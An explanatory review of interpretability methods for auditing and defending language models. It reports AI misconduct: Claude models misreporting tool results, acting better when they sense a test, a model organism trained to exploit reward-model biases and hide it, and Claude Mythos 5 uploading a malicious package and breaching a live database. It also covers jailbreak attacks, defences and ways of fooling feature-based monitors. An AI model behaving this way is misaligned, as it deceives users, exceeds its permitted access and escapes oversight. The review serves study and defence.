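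In the second case, Opus 4.6 **misreported a tool result**. A user gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

The researchers concluded that the model had relied on its own answer and noticed the discrepancy only as it replied, with no earlier plan to deceive. The NLA explanations mentioned deception and an incorrect result only at the token where the model gave its answer. Earlier explanations indicated that it had already worked out 491 while reading the problem.

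They checked this with an attribution graph, a form of circuit tracing that estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. Features for "ends in 91" were active on the original problem, before the model called the tool. When the model wrote its reply, these features influenced it more than the "ends in 92" feature that was active on the tool's output. The graph supports the account of where the number came from, but it is less informative about why the model did not mention the conflict, and that omission is what would mislead a user.

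An auditor can also use an NLA to **test a hypothesis by intervention**. The auditor edits an explanation, runs both versions through the reconstructor and subtracts one result from the other. This gives a steering vector Δ, which the auditor adds to the model's activation:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation of a single token and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while steering with a random vector had a smaller effect. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so this is good evidence that the model's representation of the reward affected its choice. But the original behaviour depended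 on small details of the prompt and did not appear when the researchers used the public version of the model.

### Unstated evaluation awareness

A safety test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in real use if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Auditors can count how often the model's output mentions that it might be in a test, but this count can miss cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

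Anthropic investigated this problem in 2025 during its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. They also became active when the model read emails that tempted it to commit blackmail. Anthropic's researchers suppressed these representations by steering to find out whether they affected the model's behaviour. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that the researchers used both SAE features and vectors from contrasting prompts, such as prompts that introduced a scenario as fictional or as real.

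Suppressing the representations made the model mention tests less often and, in some cases, misbehave more. In one scenario from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model had to build a content filter and could improve its score by using private data marked "DO NOT USE". The ordinary model didn't use the data, but with the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it did and acknowledged that this broke the rules. In another scenario, the model ran a mine that was poisoning the water of nearby villages. The ordinary model identified this as a test and refused to take part, but it kept production going when the representations were suppressed.

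Anthropic also studied how much the model's usual good behaviour depends on suspecting a test, which steering alone doesn't show. It took 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model to 100 tempting scenarios. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the features' natural activity predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, so the steering effect doesn't prove that the model behaves well only when watched. Even with the features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1.

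Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to use an NLA to measure how often Opus 4.6 suspects a test during an ordinary evaluation. Steering can't be used to measure this because it changes what the model does. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. A language model then judged whether any of the 50 explanations indicated that Opus 4.6 thought it was being evaluated. Its judgements agreed with those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

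Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports how often the explanations showed signs that the model was aware of being tested. They did so in 16% of cases on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced any suspicion there. The rate was 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and below 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on them.

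Nobody can check these percentages against the truth, because nobody can observe what the model believes. Asking it afterwards doesn't solve the problem. The question might prompt it to combine clues that it had not put together while working, and a deceptive model might lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made three comparisons in which they could predict the direction of the change:

- **Tests and real use.** Awareness should be higher in tests. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being in a test. Only two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool showed awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
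- **Steering.** The researchers added or subtracted a vector computed from prompts that did or did not state that a test was under way. On all six evaluations in the main experiment, measured awareness rose when they added it and fell when they subtracted it.
- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests. A multiple-choice chemistry problem, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

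The agreement among these comparisons is encouraging, but each has another possible explanation. Rewriting an exam question removes its exam format along with a reason to suspect a test. The judge had instructions to ignore descriptions of a task's format, but may not always have done so. The steering comparison is partly circular, because adding a vector associated with tests may lead the verbaliser to write about tests whether or not the model's belief has changed.

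The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If the judge wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, checking 50 per transcript would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9% of transcripts by mistake. Sampling can also miss real awareness. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model's output stated it openly, apparently because few of the 50 tokens came from the short passages that did so. The 26% figure therefore doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test on 26% of the problems. The method is better suited to comparing tests, for instance to find which ones need to be more realistic.

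The problem is likely to remain. In its assessment of the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The company has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can use an auditing game to measure whether a tool helps auditors. They plant a flaw in a model and ask people who don't know about the flaw to find it. In a 2025 game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective.

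Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of the same model organism, based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers first trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The developers then trained the organism to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model knows it is exploiting the biases of reward models, not just find an example of biased behavior, such as adding chocolate to an omelette recipe.

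Earlier successes in this game depended on access to the training data. In the new test, the auditor was an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers trained the NLA and the SAE only on general text without the Oxford documents. Without the organism's training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to show one of its odd habits, then found explanations that described it as a known bias of reward models. The SAE revealed individual habits, such as a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

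This is a real advantage, but the NLA agents still failed at least 85% of the time. Repeating the audit would help only if the auditor could recognise the right answer. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But the auditor would also get many wrong answers, and a real audit has no examiner to identify the right one.

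The NLA also worked only when trained on a suitable layer. Another NLA, trained on a later layer, often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. When the agents could search the documents from the organism's first stage of training, they often found the Oxford paper almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no benefit. A developer auditing its own model usually has the training data, so searching it is an important baseline.

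A single model organism may also happen to suit a particular tool. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. It covers 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests and invented citations. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess. The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and the researchers added one further tool at a time. The agent made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

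| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
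| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. They make the model produce text in unusual formats, where its training to conceal the behaviour may not apply. A helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for each tool. Without these prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them badly or not at all.

Five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering towards honesty hurt performance because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

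The agent also failed to use some of the useful evidence its tools produced. When it audited a model that cheated at programming problems, the SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never found the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. SAEs were more helpful with a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the agent detected in 8 of 16 attempts with SAEs and 1 of 16 using chat alone. Activation oracles raised the number to 14, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

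The benchmark did not include NLAs, and the auditing agent was a fairly small model that may have used the tools poorly. The SAEs and activation oracles read activations from 50 general prompts that the agent had not chosen, so they might have picked up little evidence of a behaviour that appears only in a particular context.

### Explaining ordinary behaviour

Planted flaws may make white-box tools look more effective than they are. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave obvious traces, such as activations related to reward models during a conversation about omelettes. An auditor can find these traces by looking for activations unrelated to the prompt. Odd behaviour that nobody planted often stems from the prompt, so this search may miss it.

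Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the tools on mistakes and quirks that models show without any special training. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. The researchers collected 1,294 claims of the form "this edit would change this behaviour", together with the measured results. An AI agent then had to predict whether each claim was true, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and one white-box tool. The table gives the AUROC for three agents.

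| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. Changing the number of tool calls or the agent's instructions made no difference.

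The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that the first caused the second. The NLA explanations stated the causal link in only 3 of the 479 cases where an edit changed the behaviour. They were also sometimes misleading. In one case, the user had not named a channel on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma filled in "xqc". The explanations mentioned famous streamers, so the agent concluded that Gemma had produced the name without copying it from the prompt. But Gemma had copied a default value from elsewhere in the prompt, and changing that value eliminated the behaviour.

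Predicting the effect of an edit is a narrower task than a full audit. The researchers also excluded steering and activation patching because these come close to running the experiment. But the result matters for auditors, who can usually run the experiment. Editing the prompt and sampling new replies gives direct evidence of what causes a behaviour, and a complete automated investigation cost Karvonen and colleagues only one or two dollars in fees for the investigating model. Auditors have most reason to examine a model's internals when no edit could settle the question, as with unstated evaluation awareness, but in those cases they also can't check the answer.

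### Reconstructing an incident

Investigators faced such a question after Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the incidents, and the company later found a fourth. The models were told to find a secret on a simulated target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

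In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model then used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic at first concluded that the model had believed this, but in a fuller assessment published in September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

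Much of the support for the new view came from black-box experiments. Investigators showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding transcript. The copies judged 79% of these pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

The investigators also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When they added stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to uploading the package, the share of replies acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went ahead stayed at about 45%. When the transcript stated explicitly that the system was live on the public internet, the model did not upload to it. The company concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the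 evidence in a way that let it continue.

Only the model's internals could show whether it had doubts it did not write down. The investigators found 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated. In 44 (19%), NLA explanations indicated that something was real, although no such wording appeared in the nearby text. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. It detected words of doubt such as "probably" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences.

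Both results are weak evidence of unstated doubt. In one example, the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the NLA explanation described a real one. "Real" could mean that the page had loaded properly instead of showing an error message, which would be compatible with a belief that the whole internet was simulated.

The investigators also asked the model whether its actions could cause harm. In 103 of 2,430 replies that denied it (4%), the NLA's output repeatedly described the model as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that these phrases may only describe the text the model was writing, which was an argument for continuing.

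The company calls the findings from the internals inconclusive on their own and places more trust in the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions. The internals therefore added some support, but the conclusion rested mainly on other evidence. In another incident, the internals were hardly necessary because Claude Opus 4.7 wrote openly that its target was a real company, though it assumed it had permission to attack. When investigators added a notice forbidding access, the share of replies that interacted with the target's systems fell from about 69% to 23%.

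Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning in its training data, but adding training aimed at good behaviour reduced the bias. It then recreated the PyPI scenario in a simulation to test newer models. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first that their environment was simulated. They were right, so it remains unclear how they would behave on the real internet.

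Outsiders can check only part of this work. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and has agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's access includes other transcripts and interviews with staff, who may share confidential information. To check the NLA findings, it would also need the activations, or the model and the NLA that produced them. The same limit applies to any review of the incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, in which several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. A reviewer with only the transcripts could study what the models did and wrote, but not look for doubts they didn't write down.

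## Defending a model against adversarial inputs

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the classic cases, invisible changes to a photograph make an image classifier mislabel it. Jailbreaks are similar attacks on language models, but the changes don't have to be small.

Researchers have made three claims about how interpretability relates to such attacks:

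1. Models that resist attacks are easier to interpret.
2. Examining a model's internals shows why an attack works.
3. Knowing why an attack works leads to better defences.

### Are robust models easier to interpret?

Developers usually make a model robust through adversarial training, in which they generate attacks during training and teach the model to respond correctly to them. Two 2019 studies were influential in explaining its effects: *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) credits this work with showing that attacks can exploit patterns that help a model predict the right answer but are easy to disturb. Adversarial training changes which patterns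 a model uses. Related studies mapped the pixels to which image classifiers were most sensitive, and found that people could make more sense of the maps for robust classifiers than of those for non-robust ones.

These results suggest that making a model robust can make it easier to interpret. They don't show that interpreting a model helps make it robust, because these models became robust through training on attacks, which didn't require interpreting them. A map of sensitive pixels also shows only which parts of an input matter, not how the model computes its answer from them.

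In September 2026, Elimadi tested the link on GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million weights. One copy received ordinary further training and six received adversarial training, all on the same billion tokens in the same order. During adversarial training, an automated search slightly altered the numbers that represent each token to increase the model's errors, and the model learned from both the original and altered versions. Elimadi then compared how the copies completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, a task all of them could still do with over 99% accuracy.

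The internals of the most robust copy did look simpler. An SAE reconstructed its activations with 2.65% less error, and 1,196 SAE features were active on the task, compared with 1,612 in the standard copy. Elimadi also measured how large a circuit must be to reproduce the behaviour, using a score called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (whole model − corrupted).

Each term is the strength of the preference for the right name over the wrong one. "Corrupted" refers to a run with the two names swapped. For example, if the preference is 4 for the whole model, −4 for the corrupted run and 3.2 for the circuit, then the faithfulness is 7.2/8 = 90%. The table shows how many of the model's 32,491 internal connections the circuit needed.

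| Faithfulness required | Standard copy | Most robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Fewer active features therefore did not reliably mean a smaller circuit. The robust copy was easier to explain only when the explanation had to be nearly complete. All four robust copies that passed Elimadi's checks had this advantage at 90% and 95%, as did another robust model trained on different text. Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so the ties in the middle may hide small differences.

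This result supports a limited version of the claim that robust models are easier to interpret. The evidence comes from one small model and one well-matched task, and the attacks altered the numbers that represent tokens, unlike a typical jailbreak. The experiment also did not use an interpretation to make a model more robust.

### Circuit breakers

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but the model can still write harmful text if a jailbreak gets past the refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt the activations that the model needs to write such text, whatever prompt led to it. Their main technique, representation rerouting, does not involve tracing a circuit, despite the name "circuit breakers".

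The developer keeps a frozen original of the model and trains a copy on two sets of text. One contains harmful replies. The other contains text the model should handle as before, such as ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for some models, correct refusals. If h is the original's activation and h′ is the copy's, training minimises

L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text + c₂ · ‖h − h′‖ on ordinary text.

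The cosine of two activations is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a harmful passage originally had the activation (3, 4). If the copy produces the same activation, the first term is 1. If it produces (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the first term is zero and moving the activation further cannot reduce it more. The second term penalises any change to activations on ordinary text. During training, c₁ falls by half and c₂ rises from zero to the same value, so training starts by disrupting harmful activations and gradually puts more weight on preserving those on ordinary text.

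Across ten tests, most of them jailbreaks, the average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. Scores on general ability tests fell by less than 1%. An adversarially trained version of Mistral had an average attack success rate of 31.7%.

Zou and colleagues also trained probes on the same two sets of text and stopped any reply in which a probe flagged a token. They set the thresholds so that the probes refused about as many ordinary requests as the model with circuit breakers, so the results usefully compare circuit breakers with a plain classifier. The attack figures are averages over five tests.

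| Defence | Mistral: attacks that succeeded | Mistral: ordinary requests refused | Llama-3: attacks that succeeded | Llama-3: ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.6% | 2.0% | 32.6% | 2.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 3.6% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| Small neural-network probe | 14.3% | 3.6% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.4% | 3.1% | 6.2% |

Circuit breakers did best, but the probes provided most of the same protection. The probes had an easier test because the attacks were not designed to evade them. The downside for users was also larger than the general tests suggested, since Llama-3 refused nearly three times as many ordinary requests as before.

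The more recent *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) tested circuit breakers on the same families of models and reported much less favourable results. The defence still stopped nearly all attacks developed on other models. But on harmless prompts chosen because models tend to refuse them, 77.1% of Llama-3's replies and 22.1% of Mistral's were garbled. The training had apparently disrupted activations that harmless discussions of sensitive subjects share with harmful ones. These figures may not apply to everyday requests, and they come from the developers of a rival method, who had an interest in finding faults.

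AnchorRep pushes the protected model's activations on harmful prompts away from those of a different, unmodified model, with extra terms in the loss to preserve ordinary behaviour. Its developers tested it on five models and found no garbled replies. Researchers have found attacks that get past AnchorRep, circuit breakers and similar defences.

### Latent adversarial training

Standard adversarial training of a language model is expensive because the developer must search for attacks made of words. Latent adversarial training alters the activations directly, which is much easier because they can change by any small amount. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version with two opposing goals. For each harmful request, a simulated attacker chooses a change δ to the activations that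 makes a harmful reply more likely:

minimise L(h + δ, harmful reply) over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The optimiser then adjusts the model's weights to make a refusal more likely despite the change:

minimise L(h + δ, refusal) over the weights.

L is low when the model gives the stated reply a high probability, and ε limits the size of the change. Without this limit, the attacker could replace the activations with something unrelated to the request. The researchers altered the activations at four layers spread through the model, and only for the tokens of the request. They also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's other abilities.

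Five types of attack succeeded an average of 21.8% of the time against the original Llama-3-8B, 7.2% after ordinary refusal training and 2.2% after training that included latent attacks. The last version was also trained with a related method that alters the numbers representing the input tokens, so latent training may not explain all of the improvement. That version's score on a test of general knowledge was 61.3%, down from 63.8%. On the older Llama-2-7B, latent training did as well as or better than standard adversarial training on all but one measure, with over 700 times less computation. These results are from 2024 and cover only small models, and the researchers still found prompts that worked against the defended Llama-3.

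Neither circuit breakers nor latent adversarial training requires an explanation of how any particular attack works. Circuit breakers rely only on the assumption that harmful text has distinctive activations, and latent adversarial training uses activations as a convenient place to add adversarial perturbations. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that access to a model's internals helps with defence than that understanding those internals helps.

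### Steering the model towards refusal

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) uses a direction in the model's activations that controls whether it refuses. The system steers the model along this direction only when a detector flags a request as harmful. On requests from HarmBench, a standard collection used to test safety training, attack success fell from 93.5% to 5.5%. Steering along a random direction at the same strength did not control refusal, so the choice of direction mattered.

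The detector initially flagged 78% of harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak text. After its developers added such requests to its training data, labeled as harmless, it flagged none. But once a detector has identified a harmful request, the service could send a standard refusal instead of steering the model. Much of the protection may therefore come from the detector, as in the probe-based systems at Anthropic and OpenAI.

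### Explaining jailbreaks with circuits and SAE features

Some researchers have tried to explain how particular jailbreaks work and use the explanation to stop or detect them. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuit that makes Llama-2-7B-chat begin its reply with "Sure" after a jailbreak. They used 100 successful jailbreak prompts to learn which of the model's 1.6 million internal connections it needed to produce that opening, and kept 5% of the connections as the circuit. On 50 new prompts, they removed the circuit while the model wrote its first token, then restored it for the rest of the reply.

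In the best case, the model refused 80% of jailbreaks from a broad set of harmful requests and 48% of those about hacking and theft. The baseline, which replaced the first token with a random one, produced refusals in 30% and 28% of cases. The circuit therefore contributed to the refusals, but part of the effect came from preventing the reply from starting with "Sure".

This is weak evidence for a usable defence. The researchers did not test whether removing the circuit also makes the model refuse harmless requests. The altered model nearly always began its replies the same way, so the intervention may have worked much like forcing every reply to start with "I cannot". Removing the circuit for the whole reply produced nonsense. The circuit also has about 80,000 connections, so it hardly counts as an explanation a person could understand.

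Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, wrote 30 pairs of prompts, one harmless and one adversarial, for the same Llama-2 model. For each prompt, they traced a graph of how the model's features influenced each other. Four of the 30 attacks succeeded. Attacks that changed the strength of the main paths through the graph more were more likely to succeed, with a correlation of 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72). The number of features that an attack suppressed or newly activated did not predict success.

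The measure perfectly separated successful attacks from failed ones among the 11 that moved gradually from a harmless topic to a harmful one. But only four of these succeeded, and the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. On 500 other pairs, in which the harmless and adversarial prompts were about unrelated topics, the measure was always zero because the two graphs had no paths in common. A deployed monitor would have the same problem, since users who send a jailbreak don't supply a matching harmless prompt. The researchers compared their graphs with another attribution method, which doesn't show whether the graphs detect jailbreaks better than a plain classifier.

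They also tried to block the four successful attacks by switching off the three features each attack had activated most strongly. This did not restore the refusal in any of the four cases. Those features accounted for only about 15% of the newly activated total, so the attacks' effects may have been spread over many other features. In this case, knowing what had changed inside the model was not enough to build a defence.

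SAE features can be used to write detection rules that people can read. Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, trained an SAE on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B for 1,500 harmful prompts. They discarded features that were rarely active or responded to stock phrases, which left 134 of the original 8,192. They then tried rules that combine these features, such as blocking a prompt if at least eight are strongly active on the same token.

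The rules were tested on 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The results below compare the best rule with the model's own refusals and with Llama Guard, an ordinary text classifier of similar size to the model.

| Method | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 39.2% | 0.0% |
| Best SAE rule | 78.8% | 21.6% |

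The SAE rule caught twice as many harmful prompts as Llama Guard, but it also blocked more than a fifth of harmless requests, which would make it unusable as a filter. The comparison doesn't show which method is better, since lowering Llama Guard's threshold would also catch more attacks and raise more false alarms. The rules were also not very readable. Each of the 134 features responded to several categories of harm, so a blocked user could not be told which category had triggered the rule. A plain probe on the same activations is the obvious baseline, because *Activation Monitoring* reports that simple probes can compete with strong text classifiers.

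### Can an attacker change the interpretation?

A monitor that reads features needs them to stay stable when an attacker alters the input. Li, Srinivas and colleagues used an automated search to change a single token in short texts and measured the effect on the active SAE features (*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). In Gemma-2-9B, typically only 20–30% of the features that were most active before the change remained among the most active after it. The search could also nearly double the overlap with the features of an unrelated text, and it switched off about 90% of the individual features the researchers selected.

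The model's own representation of the text appeared to change much less. Linear probes trained to detect a general property, such as whether a prompt was harmful, had a miss rate at most 4.5 percentage points higher on the altered texts than on the originals. The researchers checked the model's output only informally, by reading some of its summaries, which rarely reflected the altered token. This suggests that an attacker could mislead somebody who reads SAE features without much changing how the model represents the text. It doesn't show that probes are safe from attack, because the search targeted only the SAE.

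Even a harmless edit, replacing one word with a synonym, changed about 30% of the most active features, although it never switched the selected individual features on or off. A rule based on one strong feature may therefore be less affected by ordinary rewording than an interpretation based on the whole list of most active features.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found similar instability in five families of models and asked when an interpretation could come with a guarantee. They studied SAEs and transcoders, which are simplified networks that imitate a model's MLPs. To certify an interpretation, an auditor needs to know that the simplified network stays close to the model's computation for every input in some range, such as all versions of a sentence with synonyms swapped in. For an SAE, the condition is that

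the largest difference between any number in h and the same number in SAE(h) is at most δ, for every activation h in the range.

A program called a verifier can prove an upper bound on a model's error over a whole range of inputs, whereas testing examples can only show that the maximum error is at least a certain size. If the worst example found has an error of 0.4 and the verifier proves that no error exceeds 0.9, the maximum is between 0.4 and 0.9.

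An auditor needs guarantees that the SAE's reconstruction is accurate and that its most active features are stable. Those features could change even if the reconstruction stays accurate, and a faulty SAE that activated the same safe features for every input would be perfectly stable but useless. Even with both guarantees, the SAE may have no feature for the dangerous concept.

Most of the certification results are for GPT-2. At an early layer, the verifier could prove an error below 1 for the SAE, but paraphrasing changed the model's own activations by similar amounts. The errors grew in later layers. Taking the verifier's bound into account when training the SAE cut the provable error at the middle layer by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. The instability doesn't come only from the SAE, since replacing one word with a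 synonym also changed the model's predicted next token in 21% of cases.

These guarantees cover one layer at a time. To certify a whole model, the verifier would have to show that every possible output of one layer falls within the range checked for the next. Ladner and Althoff have not achieved this even for GPT-2, where the checked range at one layer was about five times too small. Nobody can currently provide this kind of guarantee for an interpretation of a large model under attack.

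### Checks before relying on a defence

A developer considering a defence that acts on a model's internals should make at least four checks:

- **Count both refusals and garbled replies on harmless requests.** In the tests by Wertheizer and colleagues, circuit breakers lowered Llama-3's refusal rate on harmless prompts by 48.6 percentage points. This looks like an improvement until somebody reads the replies, most of which were nonsense.
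- **Look for lost capability near the blocked subject.** The same version of Llama-3 lost only 0.18 points out of 10 on a test of general conversation, so that test missed the damage. A defence against biological misuse, for example, needs testing on legitimate biology questions.
- **Use unfamiliar types of attack and harm, including attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.** AnchorRep let through at most 1.1% of attacks developed on other models. But when researchers aimed one type of attack directly at the two largest protected models, it succeeded 40–88% of the time. Zou and colleagues found that training on one category of harm protected best against similar categories. People should also read a sample of the apparent successes, because automated graders make mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks their grader counted as successful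 had actually failed.
- **Compare the defence with a baseline that has the same data and compute.** Latent adversarial training used nine times as much computation as the refusal training it outperformed on Llama-3, so a fair baseline would give refusal training the same budget. If the defence depends on an explanation, the developer also needs a control that makes an equally large change without using the explanation. For the jailbreak circuit in Llama-2, this could mean removing a random 5% of the connections.

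## Finding misleading cues and planted triggers

A model can have a serious flaw that ordinary tests miss, even if nobody is attacking it. It may rely on a cue that happened to fit its training data, as image models do when they recognise fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Tests won't reveal this if every test example contains the cue. A model may also have a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so tests miss it if none of their examples include that trigger.

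Researchers can plant either flaw themselves, so they know the right answer when they test an interpretability tool.

### Removing a misleading cue

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The classifier took as input the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do well by using gender alone.

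On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, the classifier named the right profession only 61.9% of the time. If "nurse" counts as a guess of "woman" and "professor" as a guess of "man", it got the gender right 87.4% of the time.

They then removed the cue without using the balanced set:

1. **Find the features that matter.** Let m be the classifier's penalty, −log of the probability it gives to the right profession. The effect of an SAE feature with value f is the change in m when f becomes zero. Measuring this separately for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated it from the slope of m:

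   effect ≈ (∂m/∂f) × (0 − f).

If f is 2 and the slope is −0.3, the effect is 0.6. Removing the feature would raise the penalty, so the classifier was relying on it. For a more accurate estimate, the researchers used slopes at ten points between f and zero. They found 67 important features.
2. **Judge each feature.** The researchers read the texts that activated each feature most strongly and checked which words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. In women's biographies, some of these promoted words associated with women.
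3. **Remove the irrelevant features** by setting them to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. **Retrain if necessary** on the same biased data, with those features still removed.

The table gives results on the balanced set. The last column is the accuracy for whichever of the four groups, such as male nurses, did worst.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Gender correct | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
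| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Rival method using named concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the features almost eliminated the classifier's use of gender, and retraining made it about as accurate as one trained on balanced data. The SAE was important because the researchers could not interpret individual neurons well enough to judge them, and removing neurons was much less effective even when they used the balanced data to choose them.

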